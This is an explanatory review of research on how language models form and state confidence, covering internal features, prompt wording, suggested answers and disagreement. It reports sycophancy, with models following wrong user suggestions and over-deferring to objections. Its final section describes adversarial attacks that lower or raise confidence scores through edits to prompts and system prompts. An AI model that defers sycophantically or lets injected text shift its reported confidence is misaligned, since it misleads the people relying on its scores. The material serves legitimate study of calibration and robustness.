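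The prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, the request for a rating and a colon, after which the model wrote the rating. A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request. Yet adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to those activations moved the rating up or down. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while the same change at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieves the result later.

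In another test, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised a low rating. Copying between two questions with similar ratings caused no similar change.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the paths along which information moves between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. The difference is clear, but most ratings stayed the same, and the researchers describe the route through the line break as the dominant one in their tests and probably not the only one.

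The evaluation contained information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence was no better at detecting errors than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

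The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, the model's stated confidence depends on an evaluation of the particular answer it gave. Over a whole question set, that confidence is informative because answers that fit what the model has learned are right more often. *Wired for Overconfidence* selected confident mistakes, where the wrong answer fits what the model has learned. Obscure questions may produce many such mistakes if a false association fits as well as a true one.

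### Uncertainty in words and in numbers

Even when a model registers that a question is open, the form of its reply can hide this. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B with 450 short stories. In a typical story, a stamp is in one of three cases, and the reader can work out which one only if the story rules out the other two. In 300 of the stories, only one possibility was ruled out, so the answer remained uncertain.

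The researchers asked about each story in three ways. They let the model complete a sentence in its own words, told it to reply "I don't know" if the answer was undetermined, or asked for its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% as a number. The numerical test was lenient, because any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. (The 14% leaves out 61 replies that merely listed the possibilities or repeated the story. As a share of all 300 stories, it is 11%.)

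To find out why, the researchers used a transcoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a large number of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. Certainty did not depend on a small set of features. When the researchers switched off the 20 features most specific to it, the model stayed certain in every case. Switching off the 20 features most specific to uncertainty reduced the model's correct hedging from 99% of cases to none. Certainty therefore seems to be the default in this model, and a small group of features has to override it.

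Strengthening the same 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the verbal version and turned 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers into "I don't know". In the numerical version, it corrected 1 of 241 errors. The model had given the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, and strengthening the features was rarely enough to change that rating.

A high confidence rating is poor evidence that a model has no internal sign of doubt, since the same model can express doubt about the same story in words. An operator who collects only numbers may miss the more informative reply. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The numerical prompt asked for a rating without first asking for an answer, so a "5" might sometimes have meant full confidence that the question couldn't be settled. Numbers also performed much better in Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.68 for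 ratings from 0 to 9 and 0.71 for confidence classes.

### How a half-familiar name can lead to an invention

Doubt about a story's logic can come from the prompt, but doubt about a fact requires some indication within the model of what it has learned. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such an indication in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

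Using sparse autoencoders, which break down activity into features much as transcoders do, they found some features that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. An "unknown" feature responded to the film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan", while a "known" feature responded to the real film and player. The features worked across different kinds of name. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less active, which is unusually direct evidence that a model can register unfamiliar input.

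These features influence whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. One reason may be that the feature weakens attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it.

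The model's internal signal that a name was unfamiliar affected its refusals far more than its claims about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted those answers only slightly.

Anthropic researchers describe a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks a question, and familiar names suppress it. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but the unknown name "Michael Batkin" did not suppress the features, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly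 random sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known machine learning researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. With a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it had declined without any intervention.

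A half-familiar name may therefore be riskier than a completely unfamiliar one, because the mechanism responds to whether the model recognises the name rather than whether it has the fact the user needs. If a poet's name has appeared in many lists of poets but their birthplace hardly ever has, recognition may be enough to suppress the refusal. The model then produces a likely birthplace from its associations with the name. This would also explain why such inventions are plausible, since the associations are often correct (Karpathy does work in that field).

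Neither study measured how confident the models said they were in their invented answers, so it is still a hypothesis that recognition leads to a high confidence score. The account also seems incomplete, because strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity.

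Differences in model and task may explain why Claude declines by default while Qwen3-4B defaults to certainty. Claude's refusals concern facts that the user has not supplied, and Anthropic trains its models to decline when they don't know such facts. Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen all the available facts, so the model had to judge what followed from them.

### Internal and stated uncertainty

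If a model has an internal signal of doubt that it doesn't express, separate measurements of its internal and expressed uncertainty should differ. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured expressed uncertainty by having another model judge how doubtful an answer sounded. It measured internal uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question and calculating how much they varied in meaning. The last column of the table gives the share of PopQA questions that each model refused to answer.

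| Model | Correlation, TriviaQA | Correlation, NQ-Open | Correlation, PopQA | PopQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

For the three small models, expressed and internal uncertainty were almost unrelated on PopQA, the set with the most obscure subjects. This is partly an artefact of refusals. A model that always says "I don't know" expresses great doubt, but it scores as internally certain because its answers don't vary in meaning. Refusals don't explain the whole result, however, because Mistral and the larger Llama refused at nearly the same rate but had correlations of 0.15 and 0.59, respectively.

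Ji and colleagues also found that a single direction in the activations controls how doubtful an answer sounds. A direction found on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two question sets as directions found on those sets. The researchers added this direction to the activations when an answer was likely wrong and sounded more certain than the variation among the model's sampled answers justified. For the smaller Llama model, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all replies, averaged over the three sets, mostly because refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4% of all replies became wrong answers with a hedge. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

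More recently, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a similar gap for numbers. The researchers asked a model only for answers, without mentioning confidence, and trained a probe on its activations to estimate how often it would answer each question correctly. The estimates were well calibrated. The direction that carried this information was nearly at right angles to the one that carried the stated confidence, so a change along one barely alters the reading along the other. The two readings could still rise and fall together across questions.

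The result suggests that the model already contains much of the information needed for a good confidence score, but this doesn't guarantee a good score on unfamiliar subjects. Probes that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics did badly on code. The direction that makes answers sound doubtful can still work on a new set of questions, but the estimate of when to use it may not.

### Small models and short answers

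Nearly all these experiments used open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's weights to change its activity. Ji's 70-billion-parameter Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku are the exceptions, and both date from 2024. Anthropic's method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried on Claude, and the published cases come from that quarter. Researchers don't know whether today's largest systems have the same mechanisms.

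The questions also had short answers, so the researchers could identify the single token where each answer ends. A long report has no such token and may mix well-founded claims with invented ones. Mazzaccara and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning, and Kumaran and colleagues suppressed it in their main experiments. When Kumaran and colleagues tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small, copying activations at the line break after the final answer still changed its confidence ratings. But disrupting that position had little visible effect, because the model had also stored information about its confidence throughout its written reasoning. A repair aimed at a few components or one position could therefore fail in a model that reasons at length.

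## Experiments with rewording, suggestion and disagreement

Clinic staff can unintentionally alter a model's confidence score by rewording the prompt, suggesting an answer in their question or objecting to a reply. For example, a clinic might set a confidence threshold and later reword its prompt to get shorter replies.

### The same answer under different instructions

A new prompt usually changes a model's answers as well as its confidence scores, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. Each model answered every question once and stated the probability that its answer was right. They then used token probabilities to compute the model's confidence in that same answer when different texts came before it, including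 the bare question followed by "Answer:" and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

| Score, averaged over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For identical answers, average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. An operator who set a threshold under one prompt and used it under the other would accept far too many or far too few answers. On average, token probabilities were also worse than verbalised confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, but better after the full prompt.

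The average ECE obscures large changes, because ECE rose in some combinations and fell in others. The gap in ECE between verbalised and token-probability confidence changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its average size after the bare question (0.304). The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, more than its original size of 0.145. On each measure, the better of the two scores became the worse one in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only the clear cases.

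Which prompt gave the better ECE depended on how hard the questions were. Token-probability confidence was mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the full prompt. The full prompt gave better-calibrated token probabilities in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right.

Most of the change in AUROC came from telling the model to give only a short answer, not from asking for its confidence. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer in a full sentence when the prompt contains only a question, so a name on its own is improbable whether or not it is right. The results on multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Every prompt for those questions asked for a single letter, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.043, and the same score was better under every prompt.

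Earlier studies disagree about whether verbalised or token-probability confidence is better, possibly in part because they computed token probabilities under different prompts. Kim and Kang note that some used the prompt that produced the answer, others used a prompt that also asked for confidence, and some did not report which prompt they used. When a model scores its own answers, they recommend using the prompt that produced the answer and setting any threshold under that same prompt.

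### Definitions and missing scores

Token-probability confidence on a multiple-choice question can also be defined in two ways, as the probability of the chosen letter or as that probability divided by the total for all valid letters. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.06, the other letters 0.02 together, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.92. Its confidence is 0.06 under the first definition and 0.75 under the second. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two definitions for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five prompts on each of five question sets. ECE differed by 0.149 on average between the two definitions. For Mistral-7B on film reviews, one prompt gave an ECE of 0.891 under the first definition and 0.066 under the second.

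The table uses the second definition. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Gemma-3-4B's stated confidence averaged about 94%, but its answers were right 16% of the time. Its token probabilities were also badly calibrated, while those of Llama-3.2-3B were close to that model's accuracy. Token probabilities were better than verbalised confidence only on hard questions. On the four easier sets, the two scores typically differed little or verbalised confidence did better.

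Rewording can also make the verbalised score disappear. Under one paraphrase of the task, software could extract a number from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on film reviews, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on whether one sentence follows from another. Under three other prompts, it could extract one from at least 80% of replies in 12 of 15 cases. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden this failure, because the average success rate was 60% to 70%. ECE doesn't reveal it either, because the calculation leaves out replies without a number. An operator therefore needs a rule for missing scores. Sending those cases to a person is the safe choice, but a small edit to the prompt could then leave that person with nearly every case.

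### Scores that hardly move

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found much smaller effects of wording. They tested ten kinds of confidence score on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much the score varied among prompts that led to equivalent answers. The standard deviation was 1 to 2 percentage points for verbalised confidence on two of the sets, and 5 to 7 points for P(True).

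The two results are compatible, because all ten instructions asked for a short answer, whereas Kim and Kang found the large shift between prompts that asked for one and prompts that didn't. Swapping synonyms in an instruction probably has little effect on most scores, but changing the kind of reply it asks for can shift them a lot.

Confidence scores can be stable across prompts but poorly calibrated. On PopQA, where most questions are about obscure subjects, verbalised confidence varied by only 2 points between prompts but had an ECE of 0.61. Xia and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and measured how much more the score changed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. For verbalised confidence on PopQA, the average difference was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for P(True). A model that gives 95% for "Paris" and 93% for "Lyon" in reply to the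 same question would pass a test of robustness to wording, but its scores would barely help anyone choose between the answers.

A score with this weakness can still have a good AUROC over many questions. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question a difficulty between 0 and 1 and set the confidence equal to the average success rate on that question, whatever the answer was. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

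Changes of wording unrelated to the task can still affect the confidence score. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told three older models, including GPT-4o, to answer as an expert, as a layman, or as a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence scores followed stereotypes about these groups.

### Suggested answers

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) argue that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains, which they call suggestibility. For example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence when asked whether he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% when asked whether he was born in 1990, even though both can't be true.

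In one experiment, Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Researchers asked the model separately whether each candidate was correct, measured P(True), and added up the scores, counting overlapping answers only once. Coherent probabilities for competing answers can't add up to more than 1. The totals often exceeded 1, and they were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. For some of those questions, though, the total was close to zero, meaning the model had rejected every candidate.

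The correction divides the confidence in the model's own answer by this total. Let *f*(*a*<sub>0</sub>) be the confidence in the model's answer and *f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*a*<sub>2</sub>) and so on the confidence in its rivals. Then

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(a_0) = \frac{f(a_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a_0) + f(a_1) + f(a_2) + \dots\bigr)}$$

In this invented example, a model is equally sure of two actors' birth years until someone asks about other years.

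| Birth year suggested | Famous actor | Obscure actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 (the model's answer) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1981 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1985 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 1990 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Corrected confidence in 1980 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The divisor differs from question to question, so the correction can change the order of the scores and improve AUROC, which relabelling the scores can't do. The formula never divides by less than 1, because that would raise the model's confidence even when it gave every candidate a low score. For example, if the model gave its own answer 0.2 and all the rivals together 0.1, dividing by the total of 0.3 would raise its confidence to 0.67.

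The full method averages the corrected confidence with the agreement among repeated samples. The table compares the full method with its parts on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True), corrected | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
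| Full method | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| Full method without token probabilities | not tested | not tested | 0.161 | 0.605 |

The last row matters most to users of commercial models whose interfaces don't return token probabilities, because the method then has to use verbalised confidence instead of P(True). ECE is still better than for agreement alone, but AUROC is much worse (0.605 against 0.750). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same pattern. A user who wants to know which answers to check would do better with repeated sampling alone.

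The correction also depends on recognising when two candidates mean the same thing, because "1980" and "the year 1980" shouldn't count as different answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small additional model for this. Without it, the corrected P(True) for Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358, worse than with no correction. The method also can't detect when a model is confident in a single wrong answer. If a model gives 0.95 to a wrong answer and almost nothing to any other, the total is about 1 and the confidence stays at 0.95.

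Kim and Kang found a similar tendency to accept plausible answers. They wrote an answer into the model's reply as if the model had given it, and let the model add only the probability. On average, the correct answer received 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence. The models did give low confidence, about 18%, to answers taken from unrelated questions. On trivia questions, the standard form of a name received 11.4 points more than an alternative form also listed as correct.

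### Offering several options at once

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before deciding. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. Nine models answered questions from three sets, first without options and then with a list of the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The last column gives a rough estimate of average confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

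| Model on SimpleQA | Options | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 8% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | four | 47% | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | four | 45% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | none | 35% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | four | 73% | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Chhikara concludes that the options help to recalibrate confidence, but confidence fell by only 3 or 4 points while accuracy rose by about 40. ECE improved mainly because the list contained the right answer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't supply such a list. The wrong options also did some harm. With the list, GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong that it had got right without it, though it also got 1,569 right that it had got wrong. On the easier TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, but its ECE got slightly worse, from 0.071 to 0.083.

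A model can instead produce its own list of guesses in a single reply, with a confidence score for each. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests, this gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.338 on SimpleQA, better than plain P(True) but worse than asking about each candidate separately. They point out that a model can make the numbers in one reply add up to 100% by simple arithmetic. The total then no longer shows how many rival answers the model would have accepted.

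### When a lower score is justified

A model should sometimes become less confident when someone disagrees with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own answer a probability *p* of being right. An adviser who is right with probability *r* chooses the other answer. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

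$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

If a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 79%, and it should keep its answer. If it starts at 60%, its confidence should fall to 39%, and it should switch. In general, it should switch only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Disagreement from an adviser who is right half the time carries no information, so it should not change the model's confidence. A model defers too much if its confidence falls further than the evidence justifies.

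In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard. Most of their tests used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. After the model answered, a second prompt reported another language model's choice and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They rescaled the first model's token probabilities to match its accuracy and used them to measure its confidence.

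The researchers also varied whether the second prompt showed the model its own first answer, which they couldn't do with people, who remember what they have just answered. When they deleted the first answer from the conversation, disagreement had far too much influence on the model.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Model should switch if its confidence is below | Model usually switched if its confidence was below |
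|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest case of the model giving way, because it had been told in the prompt that the adviser was no better than chance. Some of the switching was due to random sampling, since the model occasionally changed its answer without any advice. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, whereas agreement raised it only about 10% too much. The model was therefore not simply deferring to the adviser, which would have exaggerated the effect of agreement as well.

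Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. With no advice, its confidence in that answer was 0.21 higher than the evidence justified. With opposing advice, it switched answers in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when its first answer was hidden. The table shows how far its final confidence was from the Bayesian value.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
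| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its first answer. It gives too much weight both to the objection and to having already answered, and these errors partly cancel. Its final confidence is only 0.09 too high because the two large errors happen to be similar in size, not because it updates sensibly. The balance could be different for another model or question.

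The extra confidence depended on whom the answer was attributed to. When the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another language model, seeing it did not significantly affect how often the final answer changed. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), cited by Kim and Kang, similarly report that a chat model was more confident in its own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user. A second opinion from the same model may therefore be less biased if the prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own.

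GPT-4o showed both errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers had no access to its token probabilities, so they couldn't compare its confidence with the Bayesian value.

### Suggestions from users

Users seldom say how often they are right, which makes it harder to judge how far a model should follow them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added suggestions such as "I think the answer is x" to prompts and varied how often the suggestions were right. The table shows how accuracy changed when the models predicted the outcome of an unfinished conversation, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal.

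| Model | All suggestions wrong | All suggestions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −45 points | +31 points |
| Mistral 7B | −39 points | +42 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −38 points | +29 points |
| Qwen2 72B | −21 points | +18 points |

The models followed right and wrong suggestions to a similar extent. Some of this deference could be justified, because such outcomes are partly unpredictable and a user might know more than the transcript shows. But a model that could distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones would gain more from the right ones than it lost to the wrong ones. Only Mistral gained more than it lost, and the margin was small.

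More surprisingly, the Brier score improved after suggestions in most of the tests, even when every suggestion was wrong. With only wrong suggestions, it improved by 0.076 for verbalised confidence on the conversations. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a promising sign that confidence scores are generally robust to suggestions. However, they first refitted the scores to graded answers from each mix of right and wrong suggestions. If wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 50% to 10%, the refitted score could be 10% for every answer. The Brier score would then be 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a score of 50% on every answer before the suggestions, even though the refitted scores wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

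Another of their measures, the share of the variation in correctness that a score explains beyond always stating the overall accuracy, supports this reading. On factual and reasoning questions, refitted token-probability confidence explained between 2% and 6.5%. When the researchers fitted the correction separately according to whether the user had made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be, the share rose to between 5% and 13%. An operator could do the same by recording whether each question contains a suggested answer, but would need graded answers to questions from users who are wrong about as often as its real users.

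The two studies measured rescaled token probabilities and refitted scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the confidence score a chatbot states after a user objects. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that verbalised confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence for that answer. If so, a high score after an objection may mean that the model will keep its answer, and a low score that it is about to change it, but neither would be strong evidence of whether the model or the user is right.

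Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when the second prompt contained neither the first answer nor any advice. An operator could therefore measure confidence in a separate conversation that includes only the original question. This would remove the effects of pressure and of the model's commitment to its first answer, but would also discard any real evidence in the user's objection, such as a test result that the original question left out.

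## Attacks designed to change the confidence score

Users can accidentally shift a model's confidence score by rewording a prompt or objecting to an answer. Attackers try one change after another and keep those that move the score in the direction they want.

The harm from changing a confidence score depends on whether the attacker raises or lowers it and on what happens to answers with low scores. If software sends those answers to a person, lowering scores wastes that person's time, while raising them lets wrong answers through unchecked. Lowering scores does more damage if the software ignores low-scoring items. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to pick relevant cases from a database. An attacker could make the lawyer miss important cases by editing their entries so that the model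 gives them low scores.

### Searching for words that lower the score

Obadinma and Zhu searched for small edits that lower verbalised confidence without changing the meaning of the text. If *X* is the original text, *X̂* an edited version and *c* the confidence the model then states, the aim is

$$\min_{\hat X}\; c(\hat X) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{sim}(X,\hat X) > \tau$$

Here sim is an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and *τ* is the lowest similarity the researchers accepted.

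Each attack changed one of three parts of the prompt: the user's question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which here told the model how to answer and state its confidence) or a worked example. Some attacks replaced words with synonyms or misspelt them, starting with the words that affected confidence most. Others added random typos, or randomly replaced, swapped and deleted words. All of them used only the model's replies.

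The models stated their confidence in four ways: with the answer, after written reasoning, at every step of the reasoning, or as an average over three sampled replies. They answered 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning). The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

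Synonym edits to the question lowered average confidence by 5.8 points, with drops on 29% of questions. Random word edits lowered it by 7.6 points, with drops on 43%. When confidence dropped, it dropped by about 18 points. Average confidence fell by a similar amount for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, roughly 4 to 7 points. The table shows the results of random word edits on the medical questions.

| Model | How it stated confidence | Before | After | Questions where confidence fell | Right answers that changed |
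|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | after reasoning | 89.1 | 81.4 | 29% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | at every step | 58.1 | 44.3 | 56% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | after reasoning | 96.6 | 94.8 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | at every step | 63.6 | 52.9 | 60% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | after reasoning | 93.7 | 91.8 | 15% | 31% |
| Llama-3-70B | at every step | 56.0 | 44.5 | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | after reasoning | 91.8 | 89.5 | 25% | 24% |
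| GPT-4o | at every step | 61.9 | 52.7 | 60% | 26% |

Confidence stated at every step started lower and fell further. One reason may be that the researchers combined the steps with a geometric mean, so a single low number pulls down the whole score. Averaging three sampled replies gave no protection either. On the medical questions, Llama-3-8B's confidence fell in 67% of cases with averaging, compared with 29% for a single reasoned reply. Some of these falls may be due to chance, because sampled replies vary and a search that queries the model repeatedly will sometimes get a lower number without finding a weakness.

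Edits to the system prompt had the largest effect. The researchers tested two ways of asking for confidence on all three parts of the prompt. With these, random word edits lowered average confidence by about 5 points when made in the question, 9 in the worked example and 11 in the system prompt. In the worst case, on StrategyQA, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 92.4 to 51.8, which is more than the "up to 30%" in the paper's summary. Some of the fall may have occurred because garbled instructions can stop a model from giving a number. When software found no number, the researchers recorded the confidence of a pure guess, which is 25% with four options, though they describe such cases as rare.

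### How many answers the attacks really changed

The attacks also changed many answers, and each search stopped as soon as the answer changed. Many of the recorded falls are therefore differences between the model's confidence in two different answers, and a lower score for the new answer may be justified. Obadinma and Zhu confirm that the largest falls occurred where the answer changed, although attacks aimed only at confidence also had some effect.

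Some edits may also have changed the meaning of the question. If a question asks for the safest drug for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, deleting "pregnant" leaves the text very similar but changes the right answer, so it isn't an error for a model to change its answer.

In the paper, attacks changed up to 100% of the answers that were originally right. One of the 100% cases is Llama-3-8B answering TruthfulQA questions after written reasoning. Its percentages are possible only if the model originally answered 7 of the 200 questions correctly, whereas guessing among four options would have given about 50. On the medical questions, the same model and method had 51 right answers, which is also about what guessing would give. Accuracy this low suggests that the software often misread the answer, or that replies reached the length limit before giving one. If so, some of the changed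 answers could be changes in how the reply was laid out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered well above chance, so GPT-4o's 24% in the table is more believable than Llama-3-8B's 86%.

The researchers also searched for reusable text that would lower confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They tried many candidates, combined parts of the best ones and repeated the process. One version of the search produced a string of words and another produced ordinary sentences. As a control, they added randomly chosen words about confidence, and this comparison gives another reason for caution.

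| Text added to the system prompt | Llama-3-8B: fall in confidence | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| Optimised sentences | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

The search found words that lower Llama-3-8B's confidence, by as much as 29.5 points in one setting. But random words changed 45% of its correct answers, compared with 56% for optimised words, so most of those changes did not depend on the optimisation. On GPT-3.5, the optimised words were hardly better than random ones at lowering confidence or changing correct answers.

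The optimised sentences worked better on GPT-3.5. They came from a search that started with sentences GPT-4 wrote to encourage low confidence indirectly, so they resemble disguised instructions more than harmless rewording.

### Simply asking for a different number

Undisguised instructions had a much larger effect than any of the searches. When the model gave its confidence score directly after its answer, asking for a low score in the user's message lowered the average by 61 points for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-3.5. A user's claim to be 0% confident lowered Llama-3-8B's average from about 87% to 22%. The same requests had less effect in the system prompt, where asking for a low score lowered GPT-3.5's average by 29 points.

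Plain statements could also raise confidence. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, GPT-3.5's average score rose to between 97% and 100% for all four ways of asking.

Anyone who can insert text into a prompt can therefore change the confidence score without searching for optimised text, whose main advantage is that it is harder to detect. An operator could scan prompts for requests about confidence, but this would miss some cases, because a user who honestly says "I'm completely sure about this" might also change the score without meaning to.

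### A stable score and a reliable one

Obadinma and Zhu present several results as signs that confidence scores are robust. In one test, they deleted the words of a question one by one, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence fluctuated irregularly and stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

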